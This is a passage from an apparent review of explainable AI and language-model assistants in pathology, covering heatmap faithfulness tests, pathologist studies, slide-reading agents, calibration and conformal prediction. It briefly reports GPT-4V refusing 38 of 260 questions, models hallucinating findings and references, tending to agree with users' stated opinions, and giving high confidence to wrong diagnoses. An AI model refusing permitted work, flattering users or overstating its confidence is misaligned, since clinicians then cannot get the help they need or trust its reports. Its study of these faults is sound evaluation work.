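Nobody knows in advance which tiles a model relied on, so there is no correct heatmap to compare with. But if a heatmap ranks the tiles faithfully, deleting the highest-ranked ones should quickly lower the model's score, and deleting the lowest-ranked ones should leave the score unchanged or raise it. Researchers can test this on any slide without extra labels.

Removing a tile from an attention-pooling model's input increases the weights of the remaining tiles so that they still sum to 1. In the three-tile example, the cancer score changes as follows.

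| Order of deletion | None deleted | One deleted | Two deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest attention first | 0.58 | 2.17 | 0.50 |
| Lowest attention first | 0.58 | 0.59 | −0.10 |
| Highest contribution first | 0.58 | −0.03 | −0.10 |
| Lowest contribution first | 0.58 | 2.17 | 3.00 |

Deleting the brightest tile on the attention map almost quadruples the score for cancer, while deleting the tile with the largest contribution changes the answer to benign. In *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026) summarize how the score changes as tiles are deleted in ranked order. They take the average score when the lowest-ranked tiles are deleted first and subtract the average when the highest-ranked are deleted first. A random ranking would average zero on this measure. In this example, the result is about −0.7 for attention and 1.8 for contributions.

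Even here, deleting a tile that contributed to the score can raise the score. Tile 3 contributes 0.05 towards cancer, but deleting it raises the score from 0.58 to 0.59 because the tile was less suspicious than the slide's weighted average.

Hense and colleagues ran the half of the test that removes the highest-ranked tiles first, using real slides. The figures below are for a transformer model. Lower values mean a more faithful ranking, and a value near 1 means that the score hardly fell until most of the tiles had been removed.

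| Task | Random order | Attention | One tile at a time | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metastasis in lymph nodes | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Type of lung cancer | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| HPV infection | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| TP53 gene mutation | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.24 |

Attention maps helped somewhat in finding metastases and almost not at all for HPV. These results are averages over slides that varied a lot. They also cover only slides that the model classified correctly, although pathologists most need a good map when the model is wrong.

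The 2026 study is much larger, covering 60 combinations of dataset, foundation model and pooling method, with tasks that include diagnosis, survival prediction and gene activity. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues ranked six explanation methods and a random map on every slide, from 1 (most faithful) to 7. Scoring one tile at a time had an average rank of 1.8, relevance propagation 2.1 and integrated gradients 2.8. Attention and two simple gradient methods averaged between 4.4 and 5.9, and in several settings attention was hardly better than random. Relevance propagation was the best method for transformers. The group had developed the relevance method for slides, and two of its members co-founded a pathology AI company, but the benchmark is more believable because it ranked a simpler method slightly ahead of the group's own overall.

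Attention came closer to the better methods in classification tasks, such as finding tumour and telling cancer types apart. So an attention map is more useful to a pathologist looking for a metastasis than its overall ranks suggest.

The deletion test also has weaknesses. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues argue that it doesn't give the model unnatural input, since slide models already handle slides with different numbers of tiles. This is convincing for the first few deletions but less so for the last, when only a few scraps of fat may remain. The test also measures each tile's effect separately, whereas a model may respond to a combination, such as tumour next to lymphocytes. In *Symb-xMIL*, Luo, Hense and colleagues (2026) try to capture combinations by measuring how closely a model's behaviour matches readable rules about several kinds of tissue.

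In *Explainable AI for Computational Pathology Identifies Model Limitations and Tissue Biomarkers*, Kaczmarzyk et al. edited the set of tiles to see what would change a model's prediction. Models trained to detect breast cancer metastases could overlook small tumours, and tissue outside the tumour could mislead them. Attention maps often highlighted regions that had no direct effect on the prediction. For models predicting a mutation in the IDH gene, the edits identified the tissue that caused missed mutations more reliably than attention did.

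### A faithful map of a bad model

All of these tests compare the map with the model, and the model may be wrong about the tissue. Innani and colleagues therefore separate two properties: whether changing the highlighted tissue changes the prediction, and whether the explanation makes sense to a pathologist. A faithful map that highlights a pen mark makes no clinical sense, but it exposes a fault in the model. A map that highlights the tumour when the model relied on the pen mark is worse, because it makes clinical sense and hides that fault.

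To compare heatmaps with the tissue itself, researchers need a measurement the model never saw. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues used breast cancer slides on which other researchers had measured gene activity point by point. They trained a model on the total activity in each small region and checked whether its heatmaps showed where in the region the activity was. For one gene, heatmaps from the three better methods had correlations of 0.54 to 0.78 with the measurements on three of four slides, and attention heatmaps did consistently worse. Four slides are limited evidence, but few explanation studies have such a measurement.

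They also turned heatmaps into cell counts, which a pathologist can check directly. They took the most relevant tenth of each HPV-positive slide, used software to count the types of cell in it and grouped slides with similar counts. In one group, lymphocytes and other inflammatory cells inside the tumour made up about 44% of the cells, which fits what pathologists know about HPV. In another group, the relevant cells were inflammatory cells outside the tumour, and every slide came from a tonsil. HPV-related cancers often start in the tonsils, so the model may have learned to recognise the organ, which would work well on average but fail on a tonsil cancer without HPV. In a third group, the pathologist saw none of the usual signs of HPV in five infected tumours, and some even looked typical of HPV-negative cancer. The model may have found a pattern that pathologists don't know about or another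 shortcut like the tonsil, and the cell counts can't show which.

### Examples, named patterns and altered images

A model can show a *prototype* instead of colouring the slide. A prototype is a typical example that the model treats as similar to the present case. The pathologist can check whether the two really look alike and whether the example's diagnosis is right. Sun, van Midden and colleagues (2025), in *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification*, report a prototype-based slide model that performs about as well as the leading attention-based models and lets people intervene in its predictions. The weakness, which SMILY's users also ran into, is that two images can be close in the model's vectors for a reason the pathologist doesn't care about. Innani and colleagues suggest that if the training cases nearest to a slide have conflicting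 diagnoses, the model hasn't learned that region of its vector space well, and the pathologist should be wary.

Other methods use the names that pathologists give to patterns. One of them finds the direction $v_c$ that separates images with a pattern, such as cribriform glands, from random images, much as SMILY's sliders do. It then measures how fast the model's output $f$ rises when a vector $h$ moves in that direction:

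$$\text{sensitivity} = \nabla f(h) \cdot v_c$$

If the output for high-grade cancer barely responds to cribriform glands, something is wrong with the model. This check is mainly for developers, since it describes the model's tendency over many images.

A *concept bottleneck* is more useful on a single case. Developers train the model to predict named features first, then derive the diagnosis only from those. A prostate model might score fused glands at 0.8 and cribriform glands at 0.1, and assign Gleason pattern 4. A pathologist who thinks the glands only look fused because of the angle of the cut can lower the fused-gland score and see whether the pattern drops to 3. *Translating Features to Findings*, a review of AI for melanoma, describes the same approach using features such as pagetoid spread, in which tumour cells scatter upwards through the skin, and notes that pathologists can verify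 or contest each step.

Unlike a heatmap, this lets pathologists trace and override a finding, but the concept names can mislead. Masaryk University's *Explainable AI (In medical image processing)*, a set of teaching slides, points out that a number labelled with a concept can also carry other information. The "fused glands" value might also encode which scanner was used, if that helped in training, and correcting the value would then change more than the pathologist intended. Developers also need pathologists to label the features, which is expensive, and pathologists disagree about them for the same reasons they disagree about grades.

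*Counterfactual* images show what would have to change for the model to give a different answer. In one method, a generator network encodes the real image as a vector $w'$, finds the direction $D$ in which the model's output rises or falls, and draws a new image from $w' + \alpha D$. If the nucleoli shrink as the prediction moves from cancer to benign, the model is responding to a sensible feature, but it may have learned the stain if only the shade of pink changes. The generator can draw tissue that couldn't exist, which makes the comparison worthless. Kaczmarzyk et al. avoid this by adding and removing real tiles.

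### What pathologists make of explanations

An explanation that passes every test of faithfulness can still confuse the person reading it. *Improving Workflow Integration with xPath* (2020) reports several cases in which the pixel heatmaps beside suspected mitoses failed to explain the detection and confused the participants, although they could still look at the cell and decide for themselves.

*The Explainability Paradox* (Evans, Retzlaff and colleagues, 2022) examines how people in pathology interpret different kinds of explanation. The task was counting cells stained for Ki-67, and the Masaryk slides list five kinds of explanation: heatmaps, named concepts, prototypes, counterfactuals and trust scores, which reflect how closely a case resembles familiar ones. The 25 people who answered the questionnaire were 12 consultants, 4 trainee pathologists, 6 researchers and 3 technicians. Evans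 and colleagues conclude that developers face dilemmas, and they propose principles for safer designs. A sample this small and mixed is better suited to finding problems than to ranking methods.

An attention map, which gives each tile a single colour, is easy to read because it omits the tile's context, its interactions with other tiles and whether it counted for or against the model's prediction. A display that showed all of this could take longer to read than the tissue.

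Manz, Bäcker and colleagues asked all 15 pathologists in one German hospital department to rate five heatmap methods for Gleason grading (*Do explainable AI (XAI) methods improve the acceptance of AI*, 2025). The pathologists saw the AI's grade and each heatmap over the original slide, answered the same questions for every method in random order, and then ranked the five. They preferred Grad-CAM++, which highlights broad regions, and most of them found the explanations helpful. The researchers also noticed that participants lacked information about AI, especially about explanation methods.

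The study measured opinions, not grading accuracy. The less popular methods included integrated gradients, which marks scattered pixels in this setting. Manz and colleagues describe it as often hard to interpret, but it was among the three most faithful methods in the deletion tests. These results don't contradict each other, because the deletion tests ranked whole tiles in slide-level models, while Manz and colleagues' model graded single tiles. They do show why a method's popularity can't replace a test of its faithfulness. Pathologists can't tell from a smooth, well-placed heatmap whether the model used the highlighted tissue. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) cites evidence that some explanations depend too little on the trained model to describe how it reaches its decisions.

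### Whether explanations improve decisions

To find out whether an explanation helps, researchers have to test the same AI with and without it. Most reader studies instead compare reading with AI to reading without it. The readers in the BRAVE study saw a probability and a heatmap together, so their improvement could have come entirely from the probability.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* makes a more direct comparison, though in dermatology. Seventy-six dermatologists diagnosed 16 images of moles and melanomas. Their balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 2.8 percentage points higher with an AI that gave detailed explanations in dermatological terms than with a standard AI. The gain was real but small, equivalent to about half an image per dermatologist, and the explanations were much richer than a heatmap. Eye tracking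 showed that the dermatologists looked harder at the image when they disagreed with the AI, which is desirable.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* is a systematic review across specialties. Of 33 studies that assessed trust, 24 found that explanations increased it. Of 34 that assessed decisions, 23 found better diagnostic performance and 4 found no significant change. These totals combine studies that made different comparisons. In one study, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI assistance that included heatmaps, but the AI's answer alone may account for much of that gain. In another, it rose from 78.8% to 80.9% with example-based explanations, a gain close in size to the dermatology result.

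More trust is an improvement only if the AI is trustworthy, so a better measure is whether people accept correct advice and reject wrong advice more often. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes one experiment that deliberately varied whether the advice was right, in which explanations improved performance on this measure. Eleven of the reviewed studies looked at whether clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence, and 3 of those also found over-reliance or confirmation bias, particularly when explanations seemed very reassuring or time was short. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) found that wrong advice can overturn a pathologist's correct judgment.

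### Is explanation necessary?

Some experts think that good performance is enough. Innani and colleagues describe a panel of 37 experts convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology, which classed reliable reference data, performance and generalisability as essential for AI biomarkers, but explainability only as recommended. On this view, doctors can use a tool without an account of every prediction if it has succeeded in clinical trials and gives reproducible results. Ghassemi and colleagues go further and argue that current explanation methods offer false hope for decisions about individual patients. The deletion tests support their argument in the case of attention maps. If a map is little better than random and still makes the pathologist more confident, the patient would be better off if the pathologist didn't see the map.

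The argument for explaining a model's findings is that a pathologist can't properly overrule one without some idea of what it is based on. Manz and colleagues read the European Union's medical device rules as requiring assistance systems to explain their proposals. *Survey of XAI in digital pathology* (2020) describes a strong rationale for better explanations, but also a risk that overconfidence in them could endanger patients. Innani and colleagues hold that explanation isn't always necessary but matters most for high-stakes decisions and early adoption.

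Specifying who will use the explanation resolves much of this disagreement. The tonsil result is a good reason for developers and regulators to examine what a model responds to before hospitals use it. A validation study could easily miss that shortcut if most of its tonsil cancers were HPV-positive, as they would be in many hospitals. Developers also have time to run several methods, compare them and delete tiles. Innani and colleagues recommend reporting at least one gradient method and one that alters the input, and treating disagreement between them as a reason for review.

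A pathologist in the middle of a case has no time to study a faithful account of 3,700 weights. For a suspected cancer, a box around the right glands is more useful. An attention map can roughly guide where to look, as long as nobody takes its brightness as evidence or its dark areas as cleared. Written rationales don't show what the model responded to either. Innani and colleagues note that models combining images and language mostly describe what is in an image, without showing which features produced a particular prediction.

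Pathologists depend most on an explanation when they have no other way to check the prediction. A laboratory can test for HPV infection if a model predicts it, but no stain can confirm in time that a patient will respond badly to a drug, so the pathologist can examine only the reasons for that prediction. Such explanations are also the hardest to judge, because pathologists often know of no pattern that the highlighted tissue should show.

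## Language models that describe slides and draft reports

With a heatmap, the pathologist has to work out what the highlighted tissue shows. A vision-language model takes an image and a question and writes an answer. A pathologist can ask it what a group of glands looks like, which diagnoses would fit and which stain would tell them apart. A group at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston built PathChat, an early assistant of this kind. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2024) explain how they built it in *A multimodal generative AI copilot for human pathology*.

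### Joining an image encoder to a language model

In PathChat, an encoder turns the image into vectors, a language model writes the answer, and a small network called a projector connects the two. The encoder started as UNI, a pathology foundation model trained on over 100 million tiles. It was then trained further on 1.18 million captioned images, so that an image and a text describing it get similar vectors.

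The language model is the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. It represents each token, usually a word or part of a word, as a vector of 5,120 numbers. The projector condenses the image into 128 vectors of the same length, so that Llama 2 can process them alongside the words of the question.

The group first trained the projector alone to predict captions, leaving Llama 2 unchanged. They then trained both together on about 457,000 instructions with reference answers. For an answer with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_L$, training maximised

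$$\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}, \text{question}, \text{image})$$

which is the log-probability of the reference answer, one token at a time. This rewards the model for writing what the reference says about an image, but nothing in the formula ties a phrase to a place in that image. Suppose most training texts about a certain carcinoma mention prominent nucleoli. Once the model has written the carcinoma's name, "prominent nucleoli" is a likely continuation whether or not the image shows any. Invented findings of this sort are called hallucinations, and Lu and colleagues suggest that further training on human feedback may make them rarer.

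### How pathologists judged the answers

A pathologist chose an informative region of a slide for each of 105 multiple-choice questions and listed ten possible diagnoses for each organ system. PathChat chose the correct diagnosis 78.1% of the time from the image alone, and 89.5% when it also had details such as the patient's age, history and scan results. It did much worse with the details alone, so it was using the image.

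The group also wrote 260 open questions. Seven pathologists ranked four models' answers without knowing which model had written each one. The median pathologist ranked PathChat's answer above that of GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading model at the time, on 56.5% of questions and below it on 22.3%. Two pathologists then marked every answer right or wrong and reached agreement on 235 questions. PathChat got 78.7% of those right and GPT-4V 52.3%, but the gap depended heavily on the type of question.

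| Question about | PathChat | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|
| Microscopic appearance | 73.3% | 22.8% |
| Diagnosis | 78.5% | 31.6% |
| Clinical background | 80.3% | 88.5% |
| Further tests | 80.3% | 89.5% |

GPT-4V refused to answer 38 of the 260 questions, which explains part of its low score. Even allowing for these refusals, it did well on questions about diseases but interpreted images of them poorly. A correct, fluent paragraph about prognosis or stains is therefore no evidence that a model has interpreted the slide correctly. PathChat was much better at interpreting images, but still got more than a quarter of the questions about microscopic appearance wrong.

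*DALPHIN* (Lems, Moonemans and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models on 300 cases from six countries: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and PathChat+ (the successor to PathChat). Each case had up to six questions, and on 115 of the cases a specialist in the field and three residents answered the same questions. The study found no significant difference between PathChat+ and the specialists in four of six tasks. The same was true of Gemini in two tasks and GPT-5 in one. With so few cases, this doesn't show that PathChat+ is as good as a specialist in those four tasks. Three of PathChat+'s developers co-wrote the study.

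Lems and colleagues scored answers to open questions by how closely their wording and meaning matched the reference answer. They warn that such scores can miss distinctions that matter to a pathologist. For instance, "carcinoma in situ" and "invasive carcinoma" share the word "carcinoma" but can lead to very different treatment.

### An agent that chooses its own views

In all of these tests, a pathologist had already chosen the regions to show the model. *A Clinical-Grade Agentic and Generative AI-driven Copilot for Human Pathology* (Chen, Weishaupt and colleagues, 2025) describes SlideSeek, a system built around PathChat+ that finds the regions itself. SlideSeek is an agent, meaning that its language models send commands to other software, here a slide viewer, and use the result to choose the next command.

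One example is a slide of thyroid tissue. A supervisor model, OpenAI's o1, starts with a thumbnail of the slide, the coordinates of each piece of tissue and some clinical details. It writes its first hypotheses and gives each of several explorer models an area, a magnification and a list of features to look for. The explorers, which run on GPT-4o, request views from the slide viewer and pass them to PathChat+ for a description. At low magnification most of the tissue seems benign, but at high magnification the explorers find invasive cancer cells. The supervisor revises its plan after each round. Once it judges the evidence sufficient, it selects ten regions. PathChat+ examines them and returns a diagnosis of follicular thyroid carcinoma, with alternatives. A separate model then drafts the report and links the features it mentions to regions on the slide.

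One pathologist graded SlideSeek's answers on 150 slides covering 52 kinds of tumour. Its first diagnosis was right for 80.0% of slides, and one of its three suggestions was right for 92.0%. PathChat+ scored 80.0% and 93.3% when given ten tumour regions selected in advance, so SlideSeek lost almost no accuracy by searching the slides itself. SlideSeek also rated its confidence, but the rating was high for 22 of its 30 wrong first diagnoses.

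All of those slides contained a tumour, so the test can't show how often SlideSeek would report cancer in normal tissue, or when it would stop searching a slide without a tumour. On average it viewed 47 regions per slide, about 12 of them at high magnification. At 20× magnification, the average slide had 1,020 regions of the largest size that PathChat+ can process without shrinking the image. If the high-magnification views were about that size, SlideSeek examined about 1% of the tissue closely.

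Some newer agents address parts of this problem. *PlanPath* (2026) chooses among all of a patient's slides based on the question, which would matter for a prostate case with nine slides. *MMNavAgent* (Schüffler, 2026) chooses its magnification as it goes, and its reported balanced accuracy is 2.93% higher than that of a model that doesn't navigate.

*Agentic Visual Reasoning in Whole-Slide Pathology Images via Active Perception* (2026) provides the strongest evidence on how well an agent searches a slide. It introduces an agent called AdaptivePath and tests whether the agent collects enough evidence for a diagnosis, regardless of how well it writes. Pathologists made diagnoses from a sequence of images alone, without knowing whether the images came from another pathologist's viewing session, AdaptivePath, the earlier agent PathAgent or random sampling of the tissue. Their average accuracy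 was 89.7% with the images from pathologists' sessions, and AdaptivePath came closest to that among the automated methods.

### Systems trained on how pathologists work

Other groups record experts at work to teach software how to search slides. Nan, Zheng and colleagues trained a model on pathologists' reviewing behaviour and report 96.3% accuracy in sorting skin slides into five categories (*Deep learning quantifies pathologists’ visual patterns for whole slide image diagnosis*).

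In September 2026, Live Science's *AI trained to 'think' like human pathologists may be better at spotting cancer* described a study published in Nature that July. Zhi Huang of the University of Pennsylvania, a co-author of the study, compared a pathologist's search to that of a rescue helicopter, which scans the landscape before coming down for a closer look. *Pathology-CoT* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a preprint whose senior author is Huang, appears to describe the same AI system, called Pathology-o3.

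Eight pathologists at Stanford looked for colorectal cancer in lymph nodes while a standard slide viewer logged their movements about ten times a second. The raw log was too long and noisy for training, so software reduced it to a short list of commands. "Inspect" means a broad view at low magnification, "peek" means a quick look at high magnification, and each command comes with a box marking the area viewed. A model trained on 10.6 hours of these recordings proposes boxes on new slides. A vision-language model then describes the tissue in each box and combines the descriptions into a diagnosis.

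On slides from Stanford, the preprint reports a sensitivity of 100% for Pathology-o3, a precision (the share of its cancer calls that are right) of 84.5% and an accuracy of 75.4%. These figures can't all describe the same set of yes-or-no verdicts, because accuracy can't be lower than precision when a model misses no cancers. The figures for 321 slides from Sweden are consistent with each other, with a sensitivity of 97.6%, a precision of 62.9% and an accuracy of 69.4%. They imply a specificity of about 40%, so Pathology-o3 reported cancer on about six in ten cancer-free slides. It still did far better than the general-purpose models in the comparison. But Wang and colleagues didn't compare it with slide-level models that process every tile, so the results don't show that searching a slide like a pathologist works better than examining all of it.

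*PathStream* (Liao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that leaves the search of the slide to the pathologist. The researchers recorded five pathologists examining 1,791 slides from ten organs and marked the moments when something new came into view. They trained the software to describe the tissue at those moments, output nothing otherwise and propose a diagnosis at the end. On 403 sessions not used in training, its diagnoses scored 77.9 out of 100 for agreement with the reference, compared with 62.8 for the best competing model trained on the same recordings. On 500 teaching videos from YouTube, PathStream scored 50.4. Another language model assigned the scores, so they aren't comparable with SlideSeek's 80%.

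PathStream processes only the views of a slide that the pathologist has looked at. The pathologist therefore knows which tissue it covered, but it can't flag a cancer in an area the pathologist never viewed.

### What a viewing log leaves out

An agent's log can record the position, magnification and time of every view. A pathologist can use it to find tissue that the agent never viewed, or viewed only at a magnification too low to show mitoses. But the log doesn't show how the agent got from those views to its conclusion.

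Human logs have the same gap. A pathologist may stay on one spot for ten seconds because it looks malignant, because it is out of focus or because the phone rang. Wang and colleagues added the reasons afterwards by having a vision-language model draft an explanation for each view. Two pathologists who hadn't done the viewing then accepted, edited or rejected the drafts. They left over 80% of the text unchanged and took 10 to 12 seconds to check each round, with two rounds per view. The descriptions averaged 82 words at high magnification and 152 at low, so the reviewers had little time to do more than read them. The dataset therefore contains explanations that other experts found acceptable, although Wang and colleagues write in their preprint that it "captures the thinking process of expert pathologists". *CPathAgent* (2025) is further from practice because it uses model-generated viewing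 paths and reasoning.

In SlideSeek, PathChat+ makes the diagnosis and a different model writes the report. PathChat+ might reach the right diagnosis because of a quirk in the staining, and the report would still list the invasive cells the explorers had noted. Those reasons would be true of the slide and would support the diagnosis, but they wouldn't be why PathChat+ made it.

*PathNavigate* (2026) gives its answering model descriptions of selected tissue and only a short summary of the search, such as the number of candidate regions. In one example, the model is asked for the nuclear grade of a breast cancer. The descriptions mention "moderate nuclear pleomorphism" (moderate variation between nuclei), and similar past cases may supply the same wording. The model could reach "moderate" by matching phrases, so a pathologist would need to check the answer against the nuclei on the slide.

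Liao and colleagues try to train PathStream to connect its diagnosis to the evidence. A language model matches the pathologist's written findings to the views where they appeared, and training pushes PathStream's attention towards those views as it writes the diagnosis. This may improve the diagnosis, but as with attention maps, high attention doesn't prove that the diagnosis depended on those views.

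### Checking a draft report claim by claim

A pathologist can check whether a statement is true without knowing how the software reached it. For example, this invented draft for a patient with colon cancer makes at least five claims in three sentences: "The lymph node contains a 3 mm focus of tumour beneath the capsule. No tumour extends outside the capsule. The appearances are those of metastatic adenocarcinoma from the colon."

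| Claim | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The tissue is a lymph node | A capsule and normal lymphoid tissue around the focus | Only fat around the focus |
| The focus is tumour | Abnormal glands at high magnification that stain for keratin, a protein of epithelial cells | Clustered immune cells that don't stain for keratin |
| It measures 3 mm | A repeat measurement between the same two points | A different length, or two separate foci measured as one |
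| No tumour lies outside the capsule | A search of the whole capsule and the fat around it | A single group of tumour cells in the fat |
| The tumour came from the colon | A match with the patient's colon tumour, and staining for CDX2, a protein common in bowel cancers | A different appearance, and stains that suggest another organ |

A link to the right region lets the pathologist check the first two claims in seconds. The pathologist can repeat the measurement only if the software saves its end points. PathChat was not strong at giving exact locations and counts, which Lu and colleagues list as features to add.

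The claim that no tumour lies outside the capsule can't be linked to a single region, because the evidence is all the tissue around the node. A pathologist can use the agent's log to check whether it skipped part of the capsule or viewed it only at low magnification. Even a complete log wouldn't prove that the agent recognised everything it viewed.

The last sentence is an inference, and it would be easier to check if the draft also gave a differential diagnosis (a list of other conditions that could look like this), as SlideSeek does. If the draft lists stomach cancer as the main alternative, the pathologist knows which stains could distinguish it from the proposed diagnosis. Errors in different claims also have different consequences. If the tissue is actually a tumour deposit in fat with no lymph node around it, the patient still has cancer, but the stage may change.

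The natural way to score such a system would be to have pathologists check each claim in its reports against the linked tissue. SlideSeek's evaluation scored only its diagnoses. A pathologist also commented positively on two of its confidence assessments and the regions it cited, but two examples are too few to estimate how often the linked tissue doesn't support a claim.

### Errors in generated answers

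Scoring only the diagnosis misses cases where the diagnosis is right but the reasons are wrong. PathStream's results suggest that this could be common. Its final diagnoses scored well, but it correctly answered only 52% of 420 multiple-choice questions about what a clip showed and in what order. It hadn't trained on questions like these, so some of the errors may come from the format. Still, a pathologist shouldn't assume from a good diagnosis that the description leading up to it is accurate.

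Models also differ in which mistakes they make. In the DALPHIN study, PathChat+ called 16.1% of benign tumours malignant and 10.8% of malignant ones benign. GPT-5 made the opposite mistake more often, calling 33.5% of malignant tumours benign and 10.7% of benign ones malignant. When pathologists got these cases wrong, they more often chose "in situ" or "uncertain", but PathChat+ never used either label in 224 cases. This had little effect on its accuracy, because those labels were correct in only ten cases. In practice, though, a draft that never expresses uncertainty would be a serious problem for borderline prostate findings such as ASAP.

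An early mistake can also affect the rest of a conversation. GPT-5 and Gemini did better on DALPHIN's multiple-choice questions when each question started a new conversation than when their earlier answers were kept. In one case of actinic keratosis, a precancerous skin change, both gave the wrong diagnosis and then declined to answer the next question because it didn't fit that diagnosis. PathChat+ did better when its earlier answers were kept, so starting a new conversation doesn't always help. A pathologist can ask an important question both in the existing conversation and in a new one, and look at the slide again if the answers differ.

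A pathologist who states an opinion may also sway the model, because language models often agree with opinions that users state. The PathChat and DALPHIN tests used fixed questions, so they couldn't measure this. Researchers could show a model each image twice, once with "this looks benign to me" and once with "this looks malignant to me", and count how often its answer changes. The two tests also didn't count fabricated references, another known fault of language models. Some newer systems retrieve textbook pages before answering, which gives the pathologist a real page to open, but the page may have little to do with the slide.

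### From research to the clinic

The published tests of PathChat, SlideSeek, Pathology-o3 and PathStream used archived slides, recorded sessions or teaching videos. Regulators decide separately whether a system with good results on these may be used to diagnose patients. Chen and colleagues call testing in live clinical work essential. *TeamPath* (2025), which describes another assistant, notes a lack of research on how such models work with pathologists.

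In Wang's survey of Chinese pathologists, those who worked more than 43 hours a week were more willing to use language models (odds ratio about 2.3). They may also have the least time to check each claim in a draft.

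## Estimating when the AI is likely to be wrong

A pathologist who can't check everything thoroughly needs to know which of the AI's findings are most likely to be wrong. Most models give a probability or a confidence rating with each answer, but these can mislead. SlideSeek, for example, gave high confidence ratings to most of its wrong diagnoses.

### Calibrating the probabilities

A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often cancer is present. For example, of every 100 biopsies to which it gives a 0.9 probability of cancer, about 90 should contain cancer. A model can separate cancer from benign tissue very well without being calibrated. If a developer halved all of a calibrated model's probabilities, it would still rank the biopsies in the same order, so its AUC wouldn't change, but biopsies that contain cancer 90% of the time would get a probability of 0.45.

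A model's score can be far from a probability, as with the breast model BRAVE. Its developers chose a cut-off for each task and treated cases scoring below it as low-risk. *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* gives cut-offs of 0.011 for needle biopsies and 0.961 for frozen sections, which pathologists examine during an operation. A frozen section that scored 0.95 therefore counted as low-risk, which would make no sense if 0.95 meant a 95% chance of cancer.

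Developers can correct such scores afterwards. In *temperature scaling*, they divide the model's raw score $s$ by a number $T$ before turning it into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s/T}}$$

Temperature scaling divides the model's raw score by a number, $T$, before converting it to a probability. $T$ is chosen to best fit a set of cases with known diagnoses. A raw score of 4.6 gives a probability of 0.99 when $T$ is 1 and 0.91 when $T$ is 2, so a larger $T$ corrects an overconfident model.

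Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. In a hospital where 60% of biopsies show cancer, a model that gives every biopsy a probability of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the pathologist tell which ones have cancer. The same model would be badly calibrated in a hospital where 20% show cancer. Even when a probability is well calibrated and useful, the pathologist still has to decide how high it must be to act on.

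### From a probability to a set of diagnoses

*Conformal prediction* returns a set of possible diagnoses for each case. The laboratory chooses the error rate it will tolerate, and on average the set leaves out the correct diagnosis no more often than that. The method works with any model, calibrated or not.

Suppose a laboratory will accept an error rate of 5%. It has 99 biopsies that the model wasn't trained on, and it knows whether each one is cancer or benign. For each biopsy $i$ it calculates

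$$s_i = 1 - \hat{p}_i(y_i)$$

where $\hat{p}_i(y_i)$ is the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis. A cancer to which the model gave a 0.97 probability of cancer scores 0.03, and a cancer to which it gave only 0.10 scores 0.90. High scores mark the cases the model got most wrong.

The laboratory sorts the 99 scores and takes the 95th smallest as its cut-off. In general, with $n$ calibration cases and an error target $\alpha$, the cut-off is the score in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, which here is 100 × 0.95 = 95. If this score is 0.80, the set for each new biopsy includes every diagnosis with a score of 0.80 or less, meaning a probability of at least 0.20. A more accurate model would have lower scores and might have a cut-off of 0.30, so a diagnosis would need a probability of at least 0.70.

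| Probability of cancer | Probability of benign | Set with cut-off 0.80 | Set with cut-off 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.03 | Cancer | Cancer |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | Cancer, benign | Cancer |
| 0.65 | 0.35 | Cancer, benign | Empty |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | Benign | Benign |

A set with one diagnosis is a definite answer. If the set contains both diagnoses, the model can't rule out either at the chosen error rate. If the set is empty, no diagnosis was probable enough. In both cases the biopsy goes to closer review, which might mean a stain, a deeper section or a second pathologist.

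If the new biopsy comes from the same kind of patients, laboratory and scanner as the other 99, the score of its correct diagnosis is equally likely to fall in any of 100 positions among theirs. In 95 of those positions, it is no higher than the cut-off, which is the 95th score, so the set includes the correct diagnosis. This holds even if the model is poor. A model that guessed at random would have a very high cut-off and return both diagnoses for most biopsies, so its sets would usually include the correct diagnosis but wouldn't help the pathologist choose between the two.

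### A test on prostate biopsies

*Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* (Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues, 2022) used 837 biopsies from a Swedish screening trial to calibrate the method and 794 others, from the same laboratory and scanners, to test it. Without conformal prediction, the AI made 14 errors in telling cancer from benign tissue, 10 of them missed cancers. With conformal prediction and an error target of 0.1%, it made one error, a missed cancer, and flagged 175 biopsies (22%) because it couldn't rule out either diagnosis. Pathologists would have had to read 13 or 14 flagged biopsies for each error avoided.

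The single error is an observed result and does not prove that the 0.1% target will hold. Under the rule above, a laboratory needs at least 999 calibration cases before it can exclude any diagnosis at that error rate.

The share of patients with at least one flagged biopsy is also larger than 22%. The 794 biopsies came from 123 men, about six and a half each. If the flags fell at random, about 80% of the men would have at least one. The real figure is probably lower, because difficult biopsies tend to come from the same men, but a pathologist would still have to review flagged biopsies for many of them.

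Grading was much harder. Olsson and colleagues lowered the confidence level to 67% because earlier work had defined a consensus grade as agreement among two-thirds of experts. Even so, only 49% of the 354 cancers received a single, correct Grade Group, and 28% received a wrong answer. At 80% confidence, wrong answers fell to 18%, but single, correct grades fell to 37%.

In a separate group of 87 biopsies that 23 specialists had graded, the prediction sets with more than one grade typically contained two. At 80% confidence, the sets covered 83% of the specialists' individual votes, so the method's uncertainty roughly matched the experts' disagreement. A set with more than one grade can be more useful than a single doubtful grade. If it contains Grade Groups 2 and 3, for example, the pathologist knows to check the share of pattern 4.

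### The error rate is an average

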